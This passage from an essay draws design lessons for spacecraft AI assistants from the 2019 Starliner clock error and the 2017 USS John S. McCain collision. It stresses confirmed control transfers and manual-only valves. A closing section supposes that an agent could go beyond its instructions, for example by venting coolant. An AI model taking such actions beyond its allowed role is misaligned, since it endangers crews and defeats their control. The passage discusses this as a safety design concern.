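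Boeing's Starliner capsule launched without a crew for the International Space Station on 20 December 2019. Before launch, it had taken the time from its rocket at the wrong point, so its mission clock was about 11 hours off. The software acted as if the capsule were at a different stage of the flight, used too much propellant on small corrections and missed the engine burn that should have put it on course. A communication problem delayed commands from the ground. Starliner reached a safe orbit but could no longer dock with the station, and it landed two days later.

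The thrusters fired as the software commanded, and the software followed the schedule for the time on its clock, which was 11 hours ahead. Testing each part alone could easily miss such an error. The joint review by NASA and Boeing recommended rehearsing the entire flight before each mission, with as much of the real hardware as possible. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to test it with the ship's actual clock, sensors and crew rota. NASA's administrator at the time thought that astronauts aboard might have been able to take over and save the docking. That is plausible, since they would have known that they had only just launched.

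The collision of the USS *John S. McCain* is the clearest case of confusion about control. Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was entering busy waters near Singapore. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at the next console. While transferring the throttles, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console.

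The second sailor then slowed one propeller without realising the other was still at its earlier speed, which turned the ship further towards the traffic. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*, killing ten sailors.

The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also criticised the design of the controls. The ship was in a backup steering mode that let one console take control from another without the agreement of anyone at the console losing control. Several people were within a few metres of the consoles, but none of them identified the problem in time.

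The board's findings support two requirements for any machine that shares control with a crew. Both sides should have to confirm a transfer of control, and everyone nearby should be able to see who has it. The findings don't show whether an AI would have done better or worse. If an assistant could take over the valves during a coolant leak, the crew would also need to know who was in control, and they might have just as little time to find out.

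### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In the four specification errors, the AI follows incorrect instructions. An agent built on a current language model might also go beyond suitable instructions. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had withdrawn its planned release of GPT-6.1 after security worries. Such worries can cover many other things, so the withdrawal is at most indirect evidence of agents exceeding their instructions.

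The withdrawal had nothing to do with spacecraft, and an assistant that only reads sensors and suggests repairs has far fewer ways to exceed its role. But a crew shouldn't depend on a written instruction to stop the assistant from venting coolant. If only a person may open the coolant valve, engineers should give it a manual handle and no motor.
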